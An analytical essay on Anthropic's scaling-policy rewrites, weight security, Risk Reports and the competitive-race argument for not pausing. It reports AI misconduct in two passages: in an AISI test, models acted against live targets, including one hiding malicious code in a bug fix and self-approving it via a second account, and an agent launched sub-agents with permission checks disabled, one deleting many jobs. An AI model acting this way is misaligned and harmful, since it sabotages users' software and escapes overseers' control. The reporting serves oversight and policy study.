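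Timing is the best evidence an outsider has of why a company changed its rules. Anthropic changed its testing rules in October 2024 after a year's experience, seven months before it had a model that needed ASL-3. It changed the insider rule while launching that model. The stated reasons for the insider change would have been just as valid six months earlier, because they depend on how a disaster might happen and not on anything specific to Opus 4. A company can reduce suspicion by making such changes well before it needs them, or by asking an outside body to confirm that it met the old standard on the day it introduced the new one. The policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, and a change approved by the board did follow them.

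A footnote in the second version, which Anthropic kept in version 2.2, also gave the company a broader power to lower the standard. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might reduce its own required safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add only a little to the total danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

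The 2024 footnote was much broader than the emergency exception in the 2023 policy. That exception had required something like a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic had to consult governments before acting. The footnote could apply to any careless competitor, so from October 2024 Anthropic's promise to pause for security depended on what its rivals did. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic had also refused to count other companies' models when measuring how much danger its own added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The company did not cite the footnote to justify the insider change, and it gave no sign before 2026 that it had used the power.

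## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: the promise to pause withdrawn

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that contains no general promise to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it places the strongest security for model weights in the second group. Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

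### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 omits both that sentence and the steps that enforced the commitment.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs stronger security than Anthropic can provide | Interim measures; deletion of the weights if those are inadequate; no training of an equal or stronger model | No required steps; Anthropic discusses the gap in a public Risk Report |
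| Theft by criminals, terrorists and similar groups | ASL-3 Security Standard | Protections at least as strong as the existing ones |
| Theft by states | A stronger standard, not yet defined, at higher thresholds | Roughly RAND's SL4, as a recommendation to all developers |
| When to assess models | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of later improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months; no rule tied to compute |
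| AI research | Two thresholds: doing a junior researcher's job, and greatly speeding up AI progress | One threshold: fitting two years of progress into one |
| Rivals with weaker protections | Anthropic may lower its own required safeguards | Anthropic promises the higher standard only in two situations, listed in an appendix |

Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, though it weakened its commitment to stronger protections later. They also point out that Anthropic used to start with a high standard that it could relax if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

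This difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will often be the case. Under the 2024 footnote on competitors, the high standard stayed in force if the evidence was unclear, but version 3.0 leaves the company free to continue in that case.

### A halt that no company could end alone

Anthropic defended the change partly by reviewing its first two and a half years under the policy. It thought the old rules had pushed its researchers to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that the ASL-3 protections had proved affordable. But Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, and this had mostly not happened.

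One reason was that the tests gave unclear answers. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use those tests to show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic could still take precautions itself despite the uncertainty, but it had little evidence to persuade anyone else. Governments had also moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

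The other difficulty was weight security. The old policy tied each higher threshold to a stronger security standard and forbade training equal or stronger models until that standard was in place. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a future threshold had required SL5, the company would have had to stop, and could not have resumed without help from governments that had not agreed to give it. Anthropic could have avoided this by giving its undefined higher levels definitions that were easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the purpose of the policy.

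The argument shows that an endless halt was possible under the old rules, but not that one was close. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". Williams and Freund equate the old policy's next security standard with SL4, which Anthropic also recommends to the industry for its two most demanding thresholds. A policy could have promised SL4 and left SL5 to governments.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, made a stronger argument, based on time. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the thresholds calling for protection against states within about two years. Karnofsky thought the only plausible way to build that protection so quickly was to pause development, potentially for years, or to restrict the use of models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could perhaps reach SL4 this way, but he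 did not think such a slowdown was worth it for the company while others continued.

The old footnote would not reliably have solved the problem. It applied only when a rival was at or near the same threshold, so a company well ahead of everyone else would still have had to stop. According to Williams and Freund, using it would also have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. The threat of a costly halt gave the company a similar reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

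Karnofsky also doubted that the old rules had directed security work well. He said the ASL-3 requirement helped the company build up its security team but also concentrated effort on a few measures, chiefly limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He was unsure whether this was better than less impressive protection against a wider range of attacks. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know what Anthropic's security staff would otherwise have done.

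### The plans, recommendations and reports that replaced it

Version 3.0 sets out four kinds of dangerous ability, and a table gives Anthropic's own plan for each beside its recommendation for the industry. The plan and the recommendation are similar for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, and it recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights.

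Anthropic's recommendation and its own plan differ much more for models that could help teams with expert support and moderate resources create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It recommends making it unlikely that even well-staffed attackers could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which it thinks would probably mean security at about SL4. Its own plan is to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, study the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy proposals with governments, none of which would make the weights harder for a state to steal.

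The gap is similar for models that could automate AI research. The recommendation is again roughly SL4, plus protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. That is far stricter than the ASL-3 standard, from which Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders nine months earlier. The company's own plan promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not promise to reach that level of security. The plan also includes central records of AI development, which the company will search for signs of theft or sabotage.

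Anthropic's recommendations also make the required security depend on who is bound by the rules. Developers and states under a credible common regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, so a company might need to defend only against those outside it. Cooperation could therefore reduce the cost of security as well as the pressure to race. By contrast, under the sixth planned change in the table above, which concerns rivals, Anthropic's own obligations fall if there is no agreement.

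The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its own progress openly and to try not to weaken goals merely because it has missed them. It hoped the goals would push its teams as the old requirements had, since missing a published target would be embarrassing.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty at finding ways around its weapons filters. The bounty pays people for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and counted the goal as met on 6 October, almost three months early.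 The company chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result, but it published enough detail for readers to see what it had claimed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a 19 October version of the roadmap added a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI development, because rules about releasing dangerous models might not be enough.

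The other main addition is a requirement that Anthropic publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report must assess the danger from its released models and certain internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform those two bodies.

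Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a model that can greatly accelerate research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete copy and have about 30 days to comment publicly, including on the company's conduct. A model that could help create a new biological weapon would not trigger a compulsory review unless it could also greatly accelerate research. Williams and Freund conclude that, until outside review becomes routine, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic was already running trial reviews and described the arrangement as an experiment, since few organisations yet do this kind of work.

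### When Anthropic would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold corresponds to growth of about 1,200-fold (35 times 35) in a year.

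| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its protections match or exceed theirs |
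| A rival has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one rival is close, and its protections are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |
| A model has dangerous weapons abilities but is not "highly capable" | No promise to delay |

The fifth situation departs most from the original policy, which treated help with weapons as one of the main reasons to pause. The fourth may be the most likely, since several developers often have models of similar ability and Anthropic admits that it will frequently lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

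Weight security can still cause a delay in the first situation, because the argument Anthropic must make there follows its recommendations, including security at about SL4. But Anthropic must delay only while its lead is significant, and the delay shortens that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead, regarded a lead of two months or less as insignificant, and needed 18 months to reach SL4, it would stop for four months, and the promise would then lapse with 14 months of security work left. Anthropic has not said how many months make a lead significant, and it decides whether it still has one. A theft would also shorten the lead, since the thief would have the model at once.

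Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, appears to be the latest version.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the AI research threshold; adds that Anthropic might pause in situations outside the appendix |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
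| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the AI research threshold; gives the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to improve a model's safety even when the appendix does not call for it. The company described this as mostly a clarification. The addition is not a promise to pause, but it contradicts one reading of version 3.0, that the company had ruled out pausing on its own.

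The AI research threshold determines when the delay promises apply, so the changes to its technical wording matter. By July, a model could cross it in either of two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that looked likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace would square the yearly gain, so a ninefold gain would become 81-fold.

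Version 3.4 also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but a slowdown in something else, such as the growth of computing power, keeps the overall pace the same. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might continue. This is a reasonable way to detect runaway progress, but it is less suitable as a trigger for stronger weight security, since a thief would still get a model that greatly speeds up research.

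### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The strongest evidence that Anthropic had promised to pause is its 2023 policy, which committed it to pausing except in an extreme emergency. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, collected statements by employees and critics about what this commitment had meant. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and pointed to the commitment in bold type.

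Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate took place, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break its commitments. Some had said the company was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't achieve it. In the rewrite, Anthropic moved that promise into its recommendations for the industry. The conversations were private, and Habryka is a long-standing critic of the company, but Mowshowitz found his account credible.

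People may have acted on these assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3.0, partly agreed. He thought the company's early language and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

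Anthropic and its defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* he did not regard the change as a U-turn. Hubinger said he had described where the limits were but had not claimed they would never move. Karnofsky said a voluntary pause had never been a core aim of such policies. He had hoped they would make companies work harder on protections and give regulators something to copy. He pointed out that METR, which developed the idea with him, had suggested from the start that companies include a way out if others rushed ahead. But he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

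The defence is stronger for the later versions of the policy than for the first. From October 2024, the footnote on competitors made the promise conditional, and Williams and Freund think this weakens the complaint that Anthropic dropped a firm commitment. They add that many people still took the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Earlier versions had no such general condition. The board could always amend the policy, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected amendments to improve the tests and safeguards while keeping the promise to stop.

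Anthropic changed its rule through the procedure it had published, and before it had announced any model that the old rule would have stopped. It therefore withdrew the promise without breaching it, though that does little for people who had relied on the promise. Thomas said that many employees could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. When Anthropic published version 2.2 that May, it still called its policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models. The early discussions were not a decision, but the company could have told the public sooner that the commitment was in doubt.

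Even the critics did not generally want Anthropic to keep the rule. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he also thought the company should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change early was more honest than changing the rules on the day of a dangerous release. But the critics wanted people to trust Anthropic's next promise less because it had made this one and withdrawn it. Habryka objected to employees calling the new undertakings "commitments" and suggested "intending" instead.

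Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about what makes a company do difficult safety work. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals motivate people better than requirements nobody expects to meet. His main example is Anthropic's progress in stopping users from getting around its weapons filters. Mowshowitz thinks a list of goals is too weak, and worries that Anthropic will underinvest in security now that falling short no longer requires it to pause. The weapons filters support his view at least as well as Karnofsky's, because Anthropic built them when its policy made them a condition of release. Anthropic also met the roadmap goal early, which is better evidence for Karnofsky's view, but that goal was much easier than protecting weights from a state.

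Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. They value the Risk Reports, especially for internal models, and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they think a pause would have been a more credible warning to the public than a report in which the company acknowledges high risk and justifies going ahead. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports. Chris Painter of METR was similarly concerned that, without fixed limits, the danger might grow gradually without any one moment causing alarm.

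Mowshowitz wrote in April that he expected Anthropic to release its models almost regardless of which protections were ready, and that he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for long at serious cost. The six-week training delay came in November, and Amodei called it proactive, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz later wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't.

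## Continuing with the risk stated, and the argument from competition

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and since then it has been able to continue with models it cannot fully protect, as long as it explains the gap in public. It has to describe how a disaster could happen, judge how likely each route is with its current protections, admit what those protections can't stop, and show that the benefits of continuing outweigh the remaining danger. Its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. In it, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low and that its work should continue.

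### What Anthropic wrote about theft

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic still works to the ASL-3 standard, which doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states using new attack methods.

The appendix explains why this gap is likely to grow. Anthropic keeps adding computers from different providers, some of which protect their machines better than others. Its models are improving faster than its defences, so they attract more skilled attackers. Closing other routes to a model's abilities also makes the weights more tempting to steal. Checking customers' identities, keeping records of their requests and disguising the model's reasoning all make it harder to misuse or copy Claude through the public service, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. Some measures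 that a developer takes instead of pausing can therefore make its weight security problem worse.

Anthropic listed ten controls, including the two-person approvals and limits on outgoing data that it had announced in 2025. Others are good practice in large companies, such as hardware security keys, divided networks, central monitoring, and hourly identity checks for staff with powerful cloud accounts. The list doesn't include protecting weights while chips are using them, which is part of RAND's benchmark for SL4.

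A thief would have the model without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models in roughly that condition in late July, with the usual safeguards off and internet access on. It ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, a model took action against real targets on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published.

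The standard doesn't aim to stop a determined insider, so Anthropic has to rely on noticing one, and gaps in its monitoring would make a careful thief hard to detect. Its report describes an incident it noticed late. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) open-ended work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thought the deletion was a mistake but had no record to check, and its automated monitoring still did not cover every employee or all work on such clusters.

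### How Anthropic rated the remaining risk

Theft is not one of the four dangers that Anthropic rated. It matters as a way for someone else to cause them.

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 | Rating in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| AI that automates research and development | Low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low |
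| New chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic thought its formal arguments on misalignment probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it raised the rating as a precaution after the recent cyber incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) said he would have leaned towards "medium" and pointed out that nobody has strictly defined these labels.

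Anthropic's report gives numbers in its discussion of new biological weapons, which concerns well-resourced programmes of the kind states run. For each actor that might try, Anthropic put the chance of an attempt at 1 to 10%, and the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10%. If it does, the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape is 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of use or escape between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor per decade. For ten such actors, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the low and high figures thezvi quotes from the report.

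At the top of that range, even a "low" risk implies a large expected loss. Anthropic wrote that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expected a new weapon to do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, so the expected loss would be about twice that in Anthropic's example. How much of this a stolen model would add is unclear. As thezvi objected, an attempt's chance of success should depend on how much help the AI gives. The actors most likely to make such an attempt are also the thieves Anthropic's security does not aim to stop.

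Anthropic corrected its February risk rating, which it had made while wrongly believing that the filters that block help with biological weapons were on everywhere. From May 2025 to April 2026, the models used by its contractors ran without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. About 50,000 people had access, and the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse. But its judgement of its weight security depends on similar beliefs about its own systems, so it could be wrong in the same way.

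### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls without identifying the six, so readers can't tell whether the caveats apply to, for example, the two-person rule or the monitoring. The company also withheld the simplest ways to disable its monitoring of models, so that search engines would not index them and future models would not learn them in training. thezvi inferred from a review by Claude, which Anthropic included in the report, that the company might have removed another passage completely. In its February report, Anthropic had redacted the entire appendix that precedes its account of weight security.

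Publishing a list of weak points would help thieves, so some of this secrecy is justified. But it prevents outsiders from checking the part of the assessment most relevant to theft, unless someone independent reads the full text. METR has done this for other parts. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February report, METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

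In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a chapter of the August report. It describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a further outside review, but had not done so when the report came out. METR's two reviews covered automated research and misalignment, so neither was meant to assess the six caveats.

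### Why Anthropic did not pause

Axios reported in August that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. In its own report, Anthropic defended this by listing the benefits of its being at the front of the field. It said it had held back Mythos Preview, refused to give way over surveillance and autonomous weapons, supported some state safety laws, and published more about its models than it had to. It acknowledged that it also speeds up AI elsewhere, because other developers train their models on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's methods spread, and its success attracts investment. It concluded that the benefits were greater. thezvi saw some merit in the list but thought that Anthropic could not be objective about it.

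The listed benefits are a better argument for Anthropic being among the leading developers than for any particular training schedule. A company could pass that cost-benefit test and still do better to spend six weeks protecting its weights before it trains the next model. The benefits come from years of work, so a short delay would preserve nearly all of them.

Anthropic's view of its own pace changed within a month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that this and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that developers must slow down. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then limits on pace agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The limits on pace depended on others, but Johnson (2026) reported in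 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November the company delayed its next model by six weeks on its own.

### The argument that stopping alone is futile

Suppose several developers have similar models and the most careful one stops for a year while the others continue. When it resumes, the strongest models belong to companies that cared less about security, and the careful company has less money, less influence over regulation and no leading model on which to test its safety methods. On this view, a pause by one company leaves the total risk unchanged or increases it. Anthropic gave this reason for rewriting its policy in February, and Amodei argued more broadly that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

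The argument takes a particular form for weight security, because a thief can choose the least protected of several similar models. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers have equally dangerous models and each has a 40% chance of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that someone steals at least one model is about 92%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 10%, the total falls only to about 88%. With two developers, the same improvement lowers the total from 64% to 46%, and with only one, from 40% to 10%. The argument is therefore strongest when many companies have similarly capable models, and weakest for a company with a clear lead.

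This is why Anthropic still recognises a duty to delay when it is far ahead. Critics expect more of it. In discussing the February policy, thezvi relayed the forecaster Peter Wildeford's argument that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed if, even while it leads, the company does not meet the rules it recommends for everyone.

Almost every company believes it is more careful than some rival, so any developer can use the argument from competition, and if all of them do, nobody stops. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can itself encourage developers to cut corners. Developers who use the argument also treat their rivals' speed as fixed, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that others learn from its models and methods. Followers have less to copy if the leader stops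 publishing its methods and releasing its models.

A further objection, which Amodei himself found convincing for years, is that a pause is pointless unless the developer can use the time. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. This objection never applied to weight security, because a developer can rebuild networks, remove spare copies and restrict access before the dangerous model exists.

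### Protections that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written the argument into their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

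Google DeepMind's condition is looser than OpenAI's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it describes some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It also says its own use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI needs evidence before it can depart from its own standard, while Google DeepMind makes no firm promise. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it moved from a position like OpenAI's to one closer to Google DeepMind's.

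OpenAI's condition is probably hard to meet for weight security. A company can test whether a rival's released model refuses dangerous requests, but it can't inspect the rival's internal network, so it would rarely be able to confirm that the weights were poorly protected. The exception is a rival that publishes its weights, and in that case a company has much less reason to spend years guarding a model of equal ability.

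The rule that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival prevents a sudden collapse in standards but allows a gradual one. If a careless rival has almost no protection, OpenAI can satisfy the rule with a slightly better standard. Another company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's reduced standard to relax its own. The condition on overall risk is the stronger safeguard, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

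### How large the leads are

The argument from competition depends on who is ahead and by how much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate leaves out models that companies had not released to the public.

Anthropic's Model 2, the unreleased system described in the August report, looks much further ahead of the company's other models on some measures than on others. It scored only 1.5 points above them on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, a gap thezvi equates with about a month of progress. Anthropic also tests whether models can find the causes of problems that its own staff had already solved. On that test Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace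 its whole research staff would score about 85%. thezvi guessed that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal work. But the security blogger at ai.rud.is thought that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, Anthropic has no lead in Mythos 5's abilities to protect, and only the weights of stronger models such as Model 2 would be worth a state's effort to steal.

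### A test with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when delaying for security leaves a developer further ahead than carrying on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer leads its nearest rival by six months, that this rival is the only potential thief, and that a theft would wipe out the lead. Waiting 1.5 months to improve security would cut the chance of theft from 40% to 10%.

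If the developer delays, it has a 90% chance of keeping a 4.5-month lead, so its expected lead is 4.05 months. If it carries on, it has a 60% chance of keeping the full six months, so its expected lead is only 3.6 months. If the starting risk is 20% rather than 40%, carrying on gives an expected lead of 4.8 months and is the better choice. The two choices give the same expected lead when the starting risk is 32.5%.

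Let L be the lead, d the length of the delay, p the chance of theft without the delay and q the chance with it. Delaying increases the expected lead if (L − d)(1 − q) is greater than L(1 − p). The next table keeps the 1.5-month delay and the 10% final risk, and changes one other assumption at a time. The leads of four, seven and 14 months are Epoch's lowest, average and highest gaps between American and Chinese models.

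| Assumption changed | Starting risk of theft above which the delay pays |
|---|---|
| None (six-month lead) | 32.5% |
| Lead of 4 months | 44% |
| Lead of 7 months | 29% |
| Lead of 14 months | 20% |
| Rivals advance a quarter more slowly during the delay | 27% |
| A theft destroys only half of the lead | 57.5% |
| The developer counts the harm from a theft as equal to losing another 7.5 months | 20% |

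A developer with a short lead needs a much higher risk of theft to justify waiting, which partly supports Anthropic's decision to promise delays only while it has a significant lead. But the result also depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. Assuming a drop from 40% to 10% in six weeks is optimistic, because RAND expected some of the strongest protections to take years. If the risk fell only to 25%, the expected lead with the delay would be about 3.4 months, and the developer would do better to continue without it.

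The calculation does not account for who steals the model. A criminal group that steals a model does not take the developer's place in the market, so the developer keeps its lead and the damage comes from what the group does with the model. A state that is two years behind would gain much more than six months. A thief who published the weights would help every rival at once.

It also ignores the harm from misuse, which is why Anthropic first promised to pause. The last row of the table adds a crude estimate of that harm. Someone who thinks a stolen model might help to start a pandemic would weight it at far more than 7.5 months, and the delay would then be worthwhile even at a very low risk of theft. So a company that judges a delay only by its effect on the race will delay too rarely.

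However, a rival needs many thousands of chips to match the developer's research. If it lacks them, the theft destroys only part of the lead, as in the row with the highest threshold. The calculation also includes only the delay's benefit in protecting one model. Better security would protect later models too, so an early delay is more valuable than calculated.

Finally, the developer has to make its own estimate of the starting risk. Anthropic's four ratings don't provide it, because they concern the chance of catastrophe, and most thefts would not lead to catastrophe.

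### What the theory of races predicts

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first very powerful AI. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

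Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by setting its own safety just below s − D, and its chance of winning without disaster is then also just below s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than D/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

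Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about capabilities can increase it too. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It averages 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. Announcing a powerful unreleased model, as Anthropic did with Model 2, could therefore make rivals less careful.

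The teams in this model choose at the same time, so neither can influence the other with a promise. Suppose instead, in an extension of the paper's model with the same payoffs, that the leader can make a binding public commitment to complete safety before the follower chooses. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the follower wins by setting its safety just below 0.9, since it gains nothing by taking more risk than it needs to. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.45.

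The commitment backfires if the lead is larger. At a lead of 0.4, the leader could have won with a safety of 0.8. If it insists on complete safety, the follower wins with a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%. The commitment also backfires if the follower does not react. In the first example, the follower's safety was 0.1 before the commitment. If it stays there, the leader's restraint raises the risk from 80% to 90%. So whether stopping alone is futile depends heavily on whether rivals become more cautious when the leader does. They might not if they doubt the promise, think disaster unlikely, or have a third competitor close behind them.

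The Anh Han and colleagues later found, in *To Regulate or Not* (2020), that the timescale is crucial. If one team can achieve dominance soon, teams that ignore safety win and society is harmed. In longer races, private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and forcing every team to be cautious can leave society worse off. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, the short race is the more relevant case, and voluntary restraint is least likely to last there.

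Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, share in the benefits of cooperation and the harms of failure, gain little by cheating, and lose little if someone else cheats. Trust is hard to establish on weight security because no company can see how well another protects its weights. A short delay, however, limits what a company loses if others cheat. If rivals ignore a six-week delay, the company that made it loses six weeks, whereas a company that promised to stop until its weights were safe from every state could lose the race.

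## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: withholding a model and limiting who may use it

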